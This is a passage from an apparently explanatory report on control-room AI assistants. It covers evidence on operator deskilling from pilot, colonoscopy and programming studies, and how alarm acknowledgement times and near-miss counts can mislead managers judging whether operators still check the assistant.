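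These results are weaker evidence of skill *loss* than they look. The researchers tested the pilots only once and had no earlier scores or comparison group who had flown without automation, so some pilots may never have been good at these tasks. The co-pilot was also told not to point out problems, which a real co-pilot would do. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, and this link accounted for about 30 percent of the variation. Casner and colleagues suspect that daydreaming while the automation flies lets skills decay. But these pilots may simply have been less attentive that day, so some of their errors may reflect a lapse in attention rather than lost skill.

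An older experiment they describe does have a baseline. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up, but their ability to recall steps, keep track of position and recognise abnormal situations declined significantly. Unlike those pilots, an operator with an assistant still works at the plant every day.

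The difference between manual and mental skills probably applies in control rooms too. This is a concern because an assistant takes over the kind of mental work that the pilots did worst. The pilots' error rates are not a guide to operators' error rates, because a pilot with a false altimeter has seconds or minutes to sort it out, while the pressure in the solvent tank falls over hours. An operator who is out of practice therefore has time to think, open displays and call a colleague.

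### Doctors before and after AI

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software marks suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

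The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

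The centres also became busier in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas whether or not they have used AI. Consistent with this, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations *with* AI after its introduction, below the 28.4 percent they had achieved before they had it. That difference could be chance, but the software was supposed to raise detection, so lost skill may not be the only cause. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

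"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word in the title. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which describes a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. Three months would be a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after giving it up. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, which was not a significant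 change after adjustment. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in the Polish study may be temporary, appearing in examinations without AI while doctors still have it on other days and fading after it is removed for good.

If so, an operator whose assistant fails mid-shift may perform worse than one who has worked without it for a month. But the Norwegian result does not rule out lasting harm. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. The trial also had no group that never used AI, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss among the beginners.

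*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Spotting a growth on video is mostly scanning, so neither trial provides much evidence about diagnosing a plant's condition from several readings. The doctors also kept practising without AI, since many of their examinations didn't use it, whereas an operator whose assistant runs on every shift gets no such practice.

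### Newcomers who never learn

A new operator may never acquire the skill these veterans had, and this is harder to notice than skill loss because there is no earlier performance to compare with. *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026), a briefing for the data centre industry, describes companies that use AI to train recruits from other fields quickly for specific tasks. A small number of experts handle anything complicated, so the recruits never develop broader skills.

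*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with a randomised experiment. The 52 participants knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a set of tools for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

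Participants who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, while those who didn't averaged 67 percent, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. These questions were the closest to diagnosing a fault. Shen and Tamkin think participants learned by resolving errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them alone, while the typical participant with AI ran into one.

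How people used the assistant mattered a great deal.

| What participants did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
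| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are very small, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may have been the ones who asked better questions. Random assignment supports a causal conclusion only about the overall gap.

Control room trainees probably need to meet problems themselves even more than programmers do. A programmer can produce three errors in half an hour, but a trainee may wait months for a vent valve to leak. If the assistant explains the leak at once, the trainee loses one of the year's few chances to work it out. However, the experiment lasted about an hour, and its participants did not need to know Trio for their jobs. Trainee operators study for months and practise on simulators, which may make up for the chances they lose.

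A plant could be slow to notice a loss of skill because its veterans leave gradually. Suppose it replaces a tenth of its operators each year, at random, and every replacement learns with the assistant. After three years, a randomly chosen crew of three has a 2 percent chance of having no one who learned without it. After seven years the chance is 14 percent, and after fifteen it is 50 percent. If the plant tested its crews in the first three years and found no loss of skill, the result would mostly reflect the veterans' skill. This is Bainbridge's point about generations, and it applies even if the veterans forget nothing.

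### Could the assistant teach?

An assistant that explains its reasoning might also be a good instructor, available on every night shift. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised study by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those with earlier access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to produce text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant.

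The same overview also cites trials with the opposite result. AI help improved the 1,222 participants' immediate performance but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

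Records from real practice also suggest that people differ in how they learn with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. The data are observational, so the elite users may have improved for other reasons. Still, two people who hand in equally good AI-assisted work can differ greatly in what they have learned, and a supervisor who sees only that work can't tell.

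So an assistant can teach, at least over days or weeks. But in a control room, a summary usually gives the cause before anyone has asked. Operators who read it are in much the same position as the people who requested solutions, unless they have the time and curiosity to ask why.

### Could some skills be retired?

Some lost skills don't matter. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a programmer can easily correct small syntax errors with a search. Similarly, it probably doesn't matter if an operator forgets which of 1,000 displays shows the nitrogen flow, as long as the software finds it on request. Losing diagnostic skill matters more, because the operator needs it to judge whether the assistant is right.

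How much operators' diagnostic skill matters depends partly on how often the assistant is unavailable. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 faults and misdiagnoses 1 in 1,000. In the first AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 57 percent of people with an aid caught its wrong diagnosis. At that rate, operators who keep their skill would catch about six of the ten errors. Suppose the assistant is also out of service 1 percent of the time, so operators face another 100 faults alone. If skilled operators diagnose 91 of these correctly, as the unaided students did, and deskilled operators only 50, the loss of skill causes 41 more wrong diagnoses. The figure of 50 is a guess, but if the assistant is very accurate, operators' skill may matter most when it is down.

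Bainbridge also suggested having an automatic system shut down processes that are simple and cheap to stop, so that a poor diagnosis would lead to lost production rather than deaths. But many plants are expensive or complicated to stop. Operators can also defeat automatic protection when they misunderstand the plant, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut the emergency water supply. As long as people have the authority to intervene, they need to know enough to do it correctly.

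### How much evidence comes from operators?

Very little of the evidence on lost skill comes directly from process, grid or nuclear operators. The broadest source, *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022), reviews 58 documents published between 1972 and 2019, before language-model assistants existed. Of these, 28 percent concern the process industry. In the experiments it reviews, people went without practice for 17 weeks on average and three years at most.

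Longer gaps in practice led to greater loss of skill. People forgot long, fixed sequences, such as starting up a power plant, faster than continuous tasks such as problem-solving and judgement. This is mildly reassuring about diagnosis, and it partly fits the pilots, whose worst navigation errors came from losing their place in a sequence. People also retained facts well, but this was not enough to help them adapt to unfamiliar situations, where operators are most needed.

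Experiments on process control often test other people in place of operators. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, retested 76 engineering students on a simulated plant procedure after two weeks. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 participants a simulated process control task to compare ways of refreshing the skill. Studies of working professionals can be very small. ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, in *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, tried out methods of measuring skill decay on five military controllers.

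These experiments deal with skills that people stopped using, and none of them compared operators' unaided diagnosis before and after an assistant arrived. Weinschenk describes direct research on skill decay in data centres as limited. The case that an assistant will deskill control room operators therefore rests on Bainbridge's reasoning and on evidence from pilots, doctors and programmers. A randomised experiment supports the case for newcomers, but it is weaker for veterans because the best before-and-after studies have conflicting results. Nuclear plants, which Klostermann and colleagues list among the industries with mandatory refresher training, could help settle the question for veterans. If trainers recorded how well crews diagnosed faults before an assistant arrived, they would have the baseline that the pilot study lacked.

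## What can alarm acknowledgement times reveal?

Few plants are likely to have records of how well their crews diagnosed faults before an AI assistant arrived, but many have years of alarm logs. A manager can easily use these to compare acknowledgement times from before and after. Shorter times could mean that operators have become more alert or that they have stopped checking, and a manager can't tell which from acknowledgement times alone.

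### What the log records

An alarm log can record four timestamps for each alarm. Suppose the pressure in the solvent tank falls to the low-pressure limit one night while the vent is leaking.

| Time | Log entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:30:00 | Alarm raised | The reading fell to 10 millibars | Whether the gauge is right |
| 02:30:04 | Alarm acknowledged | Someone pressed the button | Whether they read the alarm or worked out its cause |
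| 02:38:00 | Action taken: operator opens a backup nitrogen supply | Someone changed the plant | Why they chose that action |
| 02:55:00 | Condition cleared | The reading rose above the limit | Whether anyone repaired the vent |

The acknowledgement time is 4 seconds, the time to action is 8 minutes, and the whole event lasts 25 minutes. The operator may have diagnosed the problem at any point in the first 8 minutes, or may never have diagnosed it. The extra nitrogen raised the pressure, so the alarm cleared while the vent was still leaking. The alarm log doesn't show whether the operator also radioed the field operator to look at the vent.

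The clearing time isn't exact either. The International Society of Automation's technical report *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) notes that an alarm can stay active after its condition has ended. Engineers often add a delay or a margin so that an alarm doesn't flicker on and off when a reading hovers around the limit.

### What the alarm standards cover

Three documents set the usual rules for alarms in process plants: ISA's standard ISA-18.2, the guide EEMUA 191 from Britain's Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), and the international standard IEC 62682. IEC 62682 adapts the 2009 edition of ISA-18.2, according to a white paper on Digital Refining, and all three documents use similar performance measures.

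Under ISA-18.2, an alarm notifies the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". According to ABB, a maker of control systems, EEMUA 191's main messages include that every alarm should be relevant to the operator and have a response that engineers have defined in advance. Pressing the acknowledge button doesn't count as that response. The current edition of the guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), covers operator response times under risk management and alarm acceptance under the design of alarm lists.

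The best-known targets concern the number of alarms. According to ABB, the EEMUA 191 target is a long-term average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady operation. Emerson, another control system maker, reports that all three documents put the most an operator can manage at 12 new alarms an hour. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

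At 12 alarms an hour, an operator has an average of five minutes for each one. In a flood, the average is less than a minute. If the operator spends 20 seconds checking each alarm before acknowledging it, ten alarms in ten minutes take up more than three of those minutes, before any diagnosis or action.

Emerson says these targets are based largely on the experience of companies on the committees. They are a sensible starting point for reducing alarms, but they don't establish how many alarms an operator can check properly. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms*, a companion to EEMUA 191, discusses why factors other than the number of alarms matter. A plant could meet every target for alarm load without anyone knowing whether its operators look at raw readings, because ISA's report doesn't cover the analysis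 of operators' actions, except to note how alarm measures relate to other measures.

Safety depends more on the time available for a response than on how quickly the operator acknowledges the alarm. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, asks in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators be able to carry out the defined response before the plant's condition escalates. With the tank's pressure falling at 4 millibars an hour, the crew has two and a half hours after the alarm before it equals the pressure outside and air can start to enter. Someone needs to find the vent by five o'clock, so it matters little whether the operator acknowledges the alarm after 4 seconds or 20.

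Plants may already have much of the data they need to study alarm acknowledgement times. BSI's *BS EN 62682* (2015), the British edition of the international standard, covers the operator's response to alarms. It lists an event log, a long-term alarm store and performance measures among an alarm system's functions.

### One average with several explanations

Suppose that an operator who compares an alarm with raw readings before pressing the button takes 20 seconds, and one who just presses it takes 4. If *v* is the share of acknowledgements that operators verify in this way, *T* the time for a verified one and *U* the time for an unverified one, the mean is

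*v* × *T* + (1 − *v*) × *U*

If operators verify 60 percent of alarms, taking 20 seconds for each, and acknowledge the rest in 4 seconds, the mean acknowledgement time is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 4 = 13.6 seconds. A year after the assistant arrives, the mean has fallen to 7.2 seconds. Every row of this table except the top one is consistent with that new mean.

| Share verified | Time for a verified acknowledgement | Time for an unverified one | Mean |
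|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (before the assistant) | 20 seconds | 4 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| 20% | 20 seconds | 4 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| 40% | 12 seconds | 4 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| 60% | 9.3 seconds | 4 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| 100% | 7.2 seconds | None | 7.2 seconds |

A manager who has only the acknowledgement time needs two more measurements to tell how operators' checking has changed. Operators could be checking a third as many alarms as before, checking every alarm much faster, or doing something in between.

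An assistant could cause either change. Operators who trust its summary may stop opening the trend. But if the assistant puts the relevant readings next to the alarm, operators don't have to find the right display, and the comparison might well take 9 seconds instead of 20. Quicker checks may also be worse. In the AutoCAMS experiments, people who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading.

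The spread of acknowledgement times is more informative than the mean. Suppose, as an invented example, that operators take 4 seconds to acknowledge an alarm they don't verify. If they verified only 20 percent of alarms, the median would be 4 seconds. If they still verified 60 percent, at 9.3 seconds each, the median would be 9.3 seconds. Real times would overlap far more, and an operator who takes 20 seconds to acknowledge an alarm may only have been on the phone.

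The calculation also depends on operators checking before they press the button. Many may press it first and then investigate. If a crew switched to that habit, its mean acknowledgement time would fall to 4 seconds even if it investigated every alarm as thoroughly as before.

### Twenty-two alarms in a railway control room

In a railway electrical control room that supplies power to lines in London, Dadashi and colleagues saw operators acknowledge alarms before investigating them. They spent 18 hours observing six operators over two day shifts and two night shifts. They filmed the handling of each alarm, noted every 15 seconds what the operator was using, and asked for an explanation afterwards.

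They divided the work into four stages: noticing the alarm, accepting it as genuine, analysing its cause, and "clearance", which meant that the operator had a plan for fixing the fault. The operator accepts an alarm with a mouse click, which should mean that they have judged it to be real, but in practice they could click before they knew much about it.

In one case, an operator clicked on the alarm banner four seconds after the siren started. He said that a circuit breaker seemed to have failed, then accepted and silenced the alarm. Four seconds later he decided that two breakers had failed. He studied the indications for another 15 seconds, then went through the event log. In another case, the operator acknowledged the alarm after three seconds and waited four more for the next page to load. He said that at that point "it could be anything". He then found that a reading had dropped, and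 compared it with the same reading at another location to confirm his explanation.

Both operators investigated properly, and a log of acknowledgement times would not distinguish them from operators who clicked and went back to their paperwork.

A fast click can also be justified. Operators expected half of the 22 alarms, usually because of testing or maintenance on the track. One operator accepted a group of alarms at once because he had set up the test that caused them. The handling times that Dadashi and colleagues list average about 23 seconds for expected alarms and 78 seconds for unexpected ones. These figures cover the whole episode and are rough because of the 15-second steps.

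Operators sometimes still checked alarms they expected. They used the telephone in 59 percent of the observed time steps for expected alarms, compared with 13 percent for unexpected ones, probably to confirm details with the maintenance team. For unexpected alarms, they relied more on the main display. A log that recorded only opened displays would therefore miss many of the checks on expected alarms.

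Expecting alarms can also lead operators to misread them. Operators described at first blaming unexpected alarms on engineering work in the same area, and said they worried about this most on night shifts. An assistant that knows the maintenance schedule could make the same mistake in writing, and the operator's quick acknowledgement would look just like a justified one.

### Other reasons for the average to change

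The mix of alarms can change the average even if nobody works differently. Based on the railway durations, the mean handling time is about 51 seconds on a shift with equal numbers of expected and unexpected alarms, and about 34 seconds on a shift where 80 percent are expected. A plant that introduced an assistant just before a season of heavy maintenance might credit or blame the assistant for a change caused by the work schedule. Other duties also matter, since the railway operators said their main difficulty was attending to alarms while busy with other tasks.

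Alarm floods can instead raise the average acknowledgement time. If ten alarms arrive together and the operator clicks through them at 4 seconds each without checking anything, the last one waits 40 seconds. The mean is 22 seconds because the alarms wait in a queue, and that is longer than the 20 seconds a careful check of a single alarm takes.

When an assistant groups related alarms, the log records one acknowledgement time for the group instead of one for each alarm. Say a leak raises five alarms, and the operator checks one for 20 seconds and dismisses the other four in 4 seconds each. The mean acknowledgement time is 7.2 seconds. If the assistant instead combines all five into one message, which the operator checks for 20 seconds, the mean nearly triples, although the operator does the same check and spends 16 seconds less on the alarms in total.

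Grouping alarms may also save operators some sorting. Dadashi and colleagues found that alarms operators described as carrying too much information took about twice as long to handle as those they described as carrying too little. If an assistant removed the duplicates, handling times could fall even if operators checked just as carefully. This comparison covers only 11 alarms, and the operators decided which had too much information.

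Where the acknowledge button also stops the buzzer, an operator may also press it early just to hear a colleague or a radio message. This is easier to detect in systems that record silencing separately.

### Predicting failures from a fuller log

A log can reveal quite a lot if it records more than acknowledgements. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which participants in the formaldehyde plant experiment had handled an upset correctly, using records that a working control room could also keep. They analysed data from 87 of the 92 participants across the three scenarios.

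For each run, the researchers counted the alarms, acknowledgements and displays opened, and measured reaction time as the time until the participant switched the affected control from automatic to manual. The data also included response time, the scenario and the kind of support the participant had. In the two tank scenarios, a run succeeded if the pressure was recovering or normal at the end and the plant had not shut down. In the reactor scenario, a run failed if the temperature reached its highest alarm.

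Their better model, which estimates probabilities from the links between these measures, correctly predicted the outcome of 89.5 percent of runs. Always predicting success would have been right about 72 percent of the time. The model caught 78 percent of the failures, and 84 percent of its failure predictions were correct. This is a useful improvement, and collecting the data required no wearable sensors.

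The number of acknowledgements did little to predict the result. In a measure of how much each item reduced uncertainty about the result, the number of alarms scored 0.26, the scenario 0.20, acknowledgements 0.08 and displays opened 0.05. A second model, which kept only the items that improved its predictions, dropped acknowledgements and kept displays opened. Reaction time wasn't useful in either model. Amazu and colleagues counted acknowledgements and did not time them, so the study doesn't directly test acknowledgement time. It does not, however, provide evidence that a quick first move is a correct one.

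The number of acknowledgements also rose and fell for different reasons. In the easiest scenario, participants with the AI panel acknowledged fewer alarms than those who had only on-screen procedures, because they fixed the problem sooner and so had fewer to acknowledge. In the alarm flood, participants with the AI panel acknowledged more alarms, but their failure rate did not differ significantly. In a comparison of prioritised and unprioritised alarms during the same flood, the group with prioritised alarms acknowledged more and failed less often. A supervisor could not have used a single threshold for acknowledgements to judge performance in all three comparisons.

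A plant would need to fix several weaknesses in the models before using one. The strongest predictor, the number of alarms, is partly a result of failure, since a participant who loses control of the plant sets off more alarms. The counts also cover the whole run, so the study doesn't show that a model could warn a supervisor halfway through. Finally, "response time" meant different things in different scenarios. In the tank scenarios it was a delay, so shorter was better, but in the reactor scenario it was how long the participant held off a temperature spike, so longer was better. A plant that combined such figures from different units would have trouble interpreting them.

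In the version of the second model that included every item, opening more displays was associated with a lower chance of failure. This fits the idea that looking at the plant helps. But Amazu and colleagues also suggest that opening many displays when one would do may be a sign of poor awareness, so a high count could come from either a careful operator or a lost one.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, examined what correlated with reaction time and display use in 47 of these participants. The group with the AI panel had responded faster but scored lower on awareness. Within that group, people who trusted the AI more reacted sooner, and people who thought it important to validate the AI's suggestions opened more displays. If the pattern is real, reaction time partly measures trust, and the number of displays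 opened reflects willingness to check the AI's suggestions.

These are only correlations, and Abbas and colleagues concentrated on those stronger than 0.4. With 25 people in the AI group, about one in twenty pairs of unrelated measures would pass that threshold by chance, and there were dozens of measures. Individual cases are also inconsistent. One participant who relied on the AI opened fewer displays and took less time than another who preferred the written procedures, but had better awareness.

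### When a click does show attention

Ulrich (2017), in *The Development and Evaluation of Attention and Situation Awareness Measures*, designed an acknowledgement task, unrelated to alarms, that does indicate where people are looking. In the Rancor reactor simulator, small rectangles sat on or beside the instruments. From time to time one began to rotate, and participants clicked on it when they noticed. The rectangles were easy to see when someone was looking at the instrument but easy to miss from elsewhere on the screen, so each click suggested that the person had been attending to that instrument.

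An eye tracker produced similar results. By both measures, participants gave roughly 45 percent of their attention to the reactor side of the plant, 30 percent to the steam generators, 20 percent to the turbine and 5 percent to the alarms. Students and eight steam-plant operators showed the same pattern.

Clicks no longer matched the eye tracker when participants were busy recovering from a turbine fault, because they were using the mouse to run the plant. Short tasks produced too few clicks to compare. Neither measure was clearly related to performance, which Ulrich attributes partly to a screen small enough to scan completely. Clicks would therefore be least reliable as a measure of attention during a plant upset, when a manager would most want to know what an operator was looking at.

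The rectangle works in quiet periods because it is hard to notice from a distance. Engineers design alarms to catch people's attention wherever they are looking, with a buzzer and a flashing banner. An operator who acknowledges an alarm has noticed the buzzer or banner, but may not have looked at any instrument.

### Fields that would separate the explanations

Four more log fields would help a plant find out why its acknowledgement times had fallen: which displays the operator opened, in what order, how long the operator took to act, and how the event ended. The plant would also need to record when the assistant's summary appeared, because an operator who opened the nitrogen trend before reading the summary was searching for the cause, while one who opened it afterwards was checking the assistant's answer.

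| Reason for faster acknowledgement | Displays opened | Order of opening | Time to action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less checking | Fewer raw readings for the same kind of alarm | Summary, then action | Probably shorter | Good while the assistant is right, worse when it is wrong |
| Quicker checking | About as many raw readings | Readings before acknowledgement | Probably shorter | No worse when the assistant is wrong |
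| Acknowledging first, checking later | About as many raw readings | Readings after acknowledgement but before action | Little change | No worse when the assistant is wrong |
| More expected alarms | Fewer overall, little change within each kind of alarm | Little change within each kind of alarm | Little change within each kind of alarm | Little change within each kind of alarm |

To compare similar alarms, the plant also needs to record whether an alarm was expected, whether it arrived in a flood and which alarms the assistant had grouped. If the assistant shows raw readings in its own panel, the log should include those readings too. Otherwise, operators who check readings there instead of opening other displays would appear to be checking less. The log would still omit phone and radio calls and glances at displays that are always open, so a low count of opened displays is a reason to ask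 the operator what happened, not proof of complacency.

The outcome field needs the most care. An entry of "condition cleared" would record the tank alarm as a success at 02:55, with the vent still leaking. The entry should state what the field operator found, next to the cause the assistant gave and the action the control room operator chose. If the assistant gives the vent as the cause and the field operator finds the vent closed and in good condition, the plant has a record of a wrong diagnosis and can check which readings the control room operator opened before accepting that diagnosis.

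## What can near-miss rates reveal?

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm or loss but did not. Suppose an AI assistant attributes a low pressure reading in a solvent tank to a faulty gauge, so the operator orders a new gauge instead of sending someone to check the vent. The pressure falls almost to that of the outside air, but then the morning sun warms the tank, the gas expands and the pressure recovers before any air gets in. Major accidents are too rare for a single plant to learn much from its own, so managers often count near misses instead. To judge whether an AI assistant has made the control room less safe, a manager may compare the counts from before and after it arrived.

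### How a near miss enters the record

A near miss is recorded only if it happens, someone notices it, someone judges it reportable and someone reports it. An AI assistant can make each of these steps more or less likely.

| Step | How an assistant could raise the count | How an assistant could lower the count |
|---|---|---|
| The near miss happens | Operators accept wrong diagnoses | Operators find faults sooner |
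| Someone notices it | The assistant flags events that people overlook | Operators open fewer trends |
| Someone judges it reportable | The assistant compares the event with the reporting rules | The assistant offers a harmless explanation |
| Someone reports it | The assistant drafts the report | Operators assume the assistant has already logged it |

In the tank example, the operator saw the low pressure but believed the gauge was wrong. That mistake caused the near miss, and it also led the plant to record only a gauge repair. A crew that doesn't realize it is mistaken has no reason to report anything, as on the Royal Majesty before it ran aground. Near-miss counts are therefore likely to leave out the events that matter most for judging an assistant.

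The last step also depends on how easy and safe it is to report. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI set up simple channels for reporting near misses and protect the people who use them. This is good advice, but a plant that opens such a channel in the same month it installs an assistant will probably get more reports whether or not the assistant has done harm.

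### A worse plant with a better record

Suppose a control room has ten near misses a year, and operators notice 40 percent of them and report every one they notice, which gives four reports. After the control room adopts an AI assistant, operators check less, so near misses rise to 15 and the share they notice falls to 25 percent. The expected number of reports is now 15 × 0.25 = 3.75. Reports fall slightly, even though near misses rise by 50 percent and unnoticed ones rise from 6 to about 11.

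The opposite can happen if the assistant is good at detecting events.

| Situation | True near misses a year | Share noticed | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Operators check less | 15 | 25% | 3.75 |
| The assistant detects more, safety unchanged | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| The assistant detects more and prevents some | 8 | 75% | 6 |

In the last row, the plant is safer, but a manager who looked only at reports would see a 50 percent increase in near misses and might remove the assistant.

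In surgery, too, the number of recorded near misses depends on how they are detected. According to *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026), conventional surgical records don't include near misses, and only continuous video monitoring can capture them. If a hospital started using software to find near misses in its videos, its recorded count would rise from zero even if its surgeons were performing as well as before.

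People still need to notice incidents even when detection is automated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. If those people had noticed half as many, and the monitors had caught none of the rest, the number of reported incidents would have fallen by about 19 percent.

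A plant can avoid part of the problem by searching its stored readings. It could count every time the tank pressure fell below 3 millibars, using the same rule for the years before and after the assistant was installed. This count doesn't depend on whether anyone was watching, but it covers only the events that somebody thought to define.

### Four reports a year

Even if operators noticed and reported every near miss, chance would hide most changes in a number as small as four. If near misses happen independently at a steady average of *m* a year, the probability of exactly *k* in one year follows the Poisson distribution:

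P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

If a plant averages four near-miss reports a year, about 9 percent of years will have one report or none, and about 11 percent will have seven or more, even if nothing about the plant changes.

Suppose the manager will accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year. If the true average is still four, a count of eight or more will occur in 5.1 percent of years, slightly above that limit, so the manager has to wait for nine or more. A count that high will occur in only about 15 percent of years if the average rises to six, and in only 41 percent if it doubles to eight.

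Combining more years or more control rooms helps.

| Records combined | Reports expected if nothing has changed | Reports needed to signal a rise | Chance of detecting a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room, one year | 4 | 9 | 15% |
| One room, three years | 12 | 19 | 44% |
| One room, five years | 20 | 29 | 60% |
| Ten rooms, one year | 40 | 52 | 86% |

Waiting five years is a poor option if operators are following wrong advice in the meantime, and the assistant's software will probably change several times. Combining ten rooms is quicker but makes a problem in any one of them harder to detect. If near misses rise by half in a single room, the combined total has only about an 8 percent chance of reaching 52. The table also assumes the old average is known exactly, but a real plant has to estimate it from a few years of records. Near misses may also cluster, for instance during a start-up,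 which would make a high count weaker evidence of a lasting change.

Collecting more data won't correct for near misses that operators fail to notice. Suppose operators in ten rooms noticed less, and the expected number of reports per room fell from 4 to 3.75. The expected total would fall from 40 to 37.5. With data from enough rooms and years, the manager would become confident that safety had improved when it had got worse.

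### When nothing has gone wrong

A plant may have no near misses to report. If a near miss has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance stays at or above 5 percent until *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a near miss, the true rate could still be about 1 percent.

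The harder problem is deciding what counts as a trial. In the earlier illustration, an assistant made 10,000 statements over 500 shifts, and ten of those statements contained an error that mattered. Operators therefore had only ten chances to show whether they would catch a serious error. If no near miss occurred, the exact calculation for ten trials allows up to a 26 percent chance that such an error leads to a near miss. The rule of three would put the limit at only 3 in 10,000 if every statement counted as a trial, including those with no serious error to catch.

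A record with no near misses is little evidence that operators check the AI assistant's output well, because many undetected errors do no harm. If each undetected error independently had a one in five chance of leading to a near miss, operators who missed ten out of ten errors would still have an 11 percent chance of recording no near misses.

The useful denominator for near misses involving the assistant is the number of times it was wrong, not the number of shifts, alarms or statements it made. Suppose the assistant makes 20 serious errors in its first year, and 20 percent of them lead to near misses. In the second year, an update cuts the errors to ten, but operators check less, so 40 percent lead to near misses. Both years have four near misses. The plant is no less safe in the second year, but each error is twice as likely to lead to a near miss. If a later update brings the errors back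 up to 20 and operators still check as little, the plant can expect eight near misses.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) also separates the chance that an AI system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. It suggests estimating the chance of failure from tests with known error rates or from logs of failures that people caught in time. Few control rooms are likely to have such logs, because an operator who spots a mistake in a summary can ignore it without recording it. Seeded faults, harmless discrepancies that the plant introduces on purpose, would supply a known denominator for calculating how often operators catch faults.

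### Do near misses predict major accidents?

Managers count near misses partly because they expect to learn the causes of accidents from them. This idea owes much to Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety. In 1931 he estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small events would reduce serious injuries in proportion.

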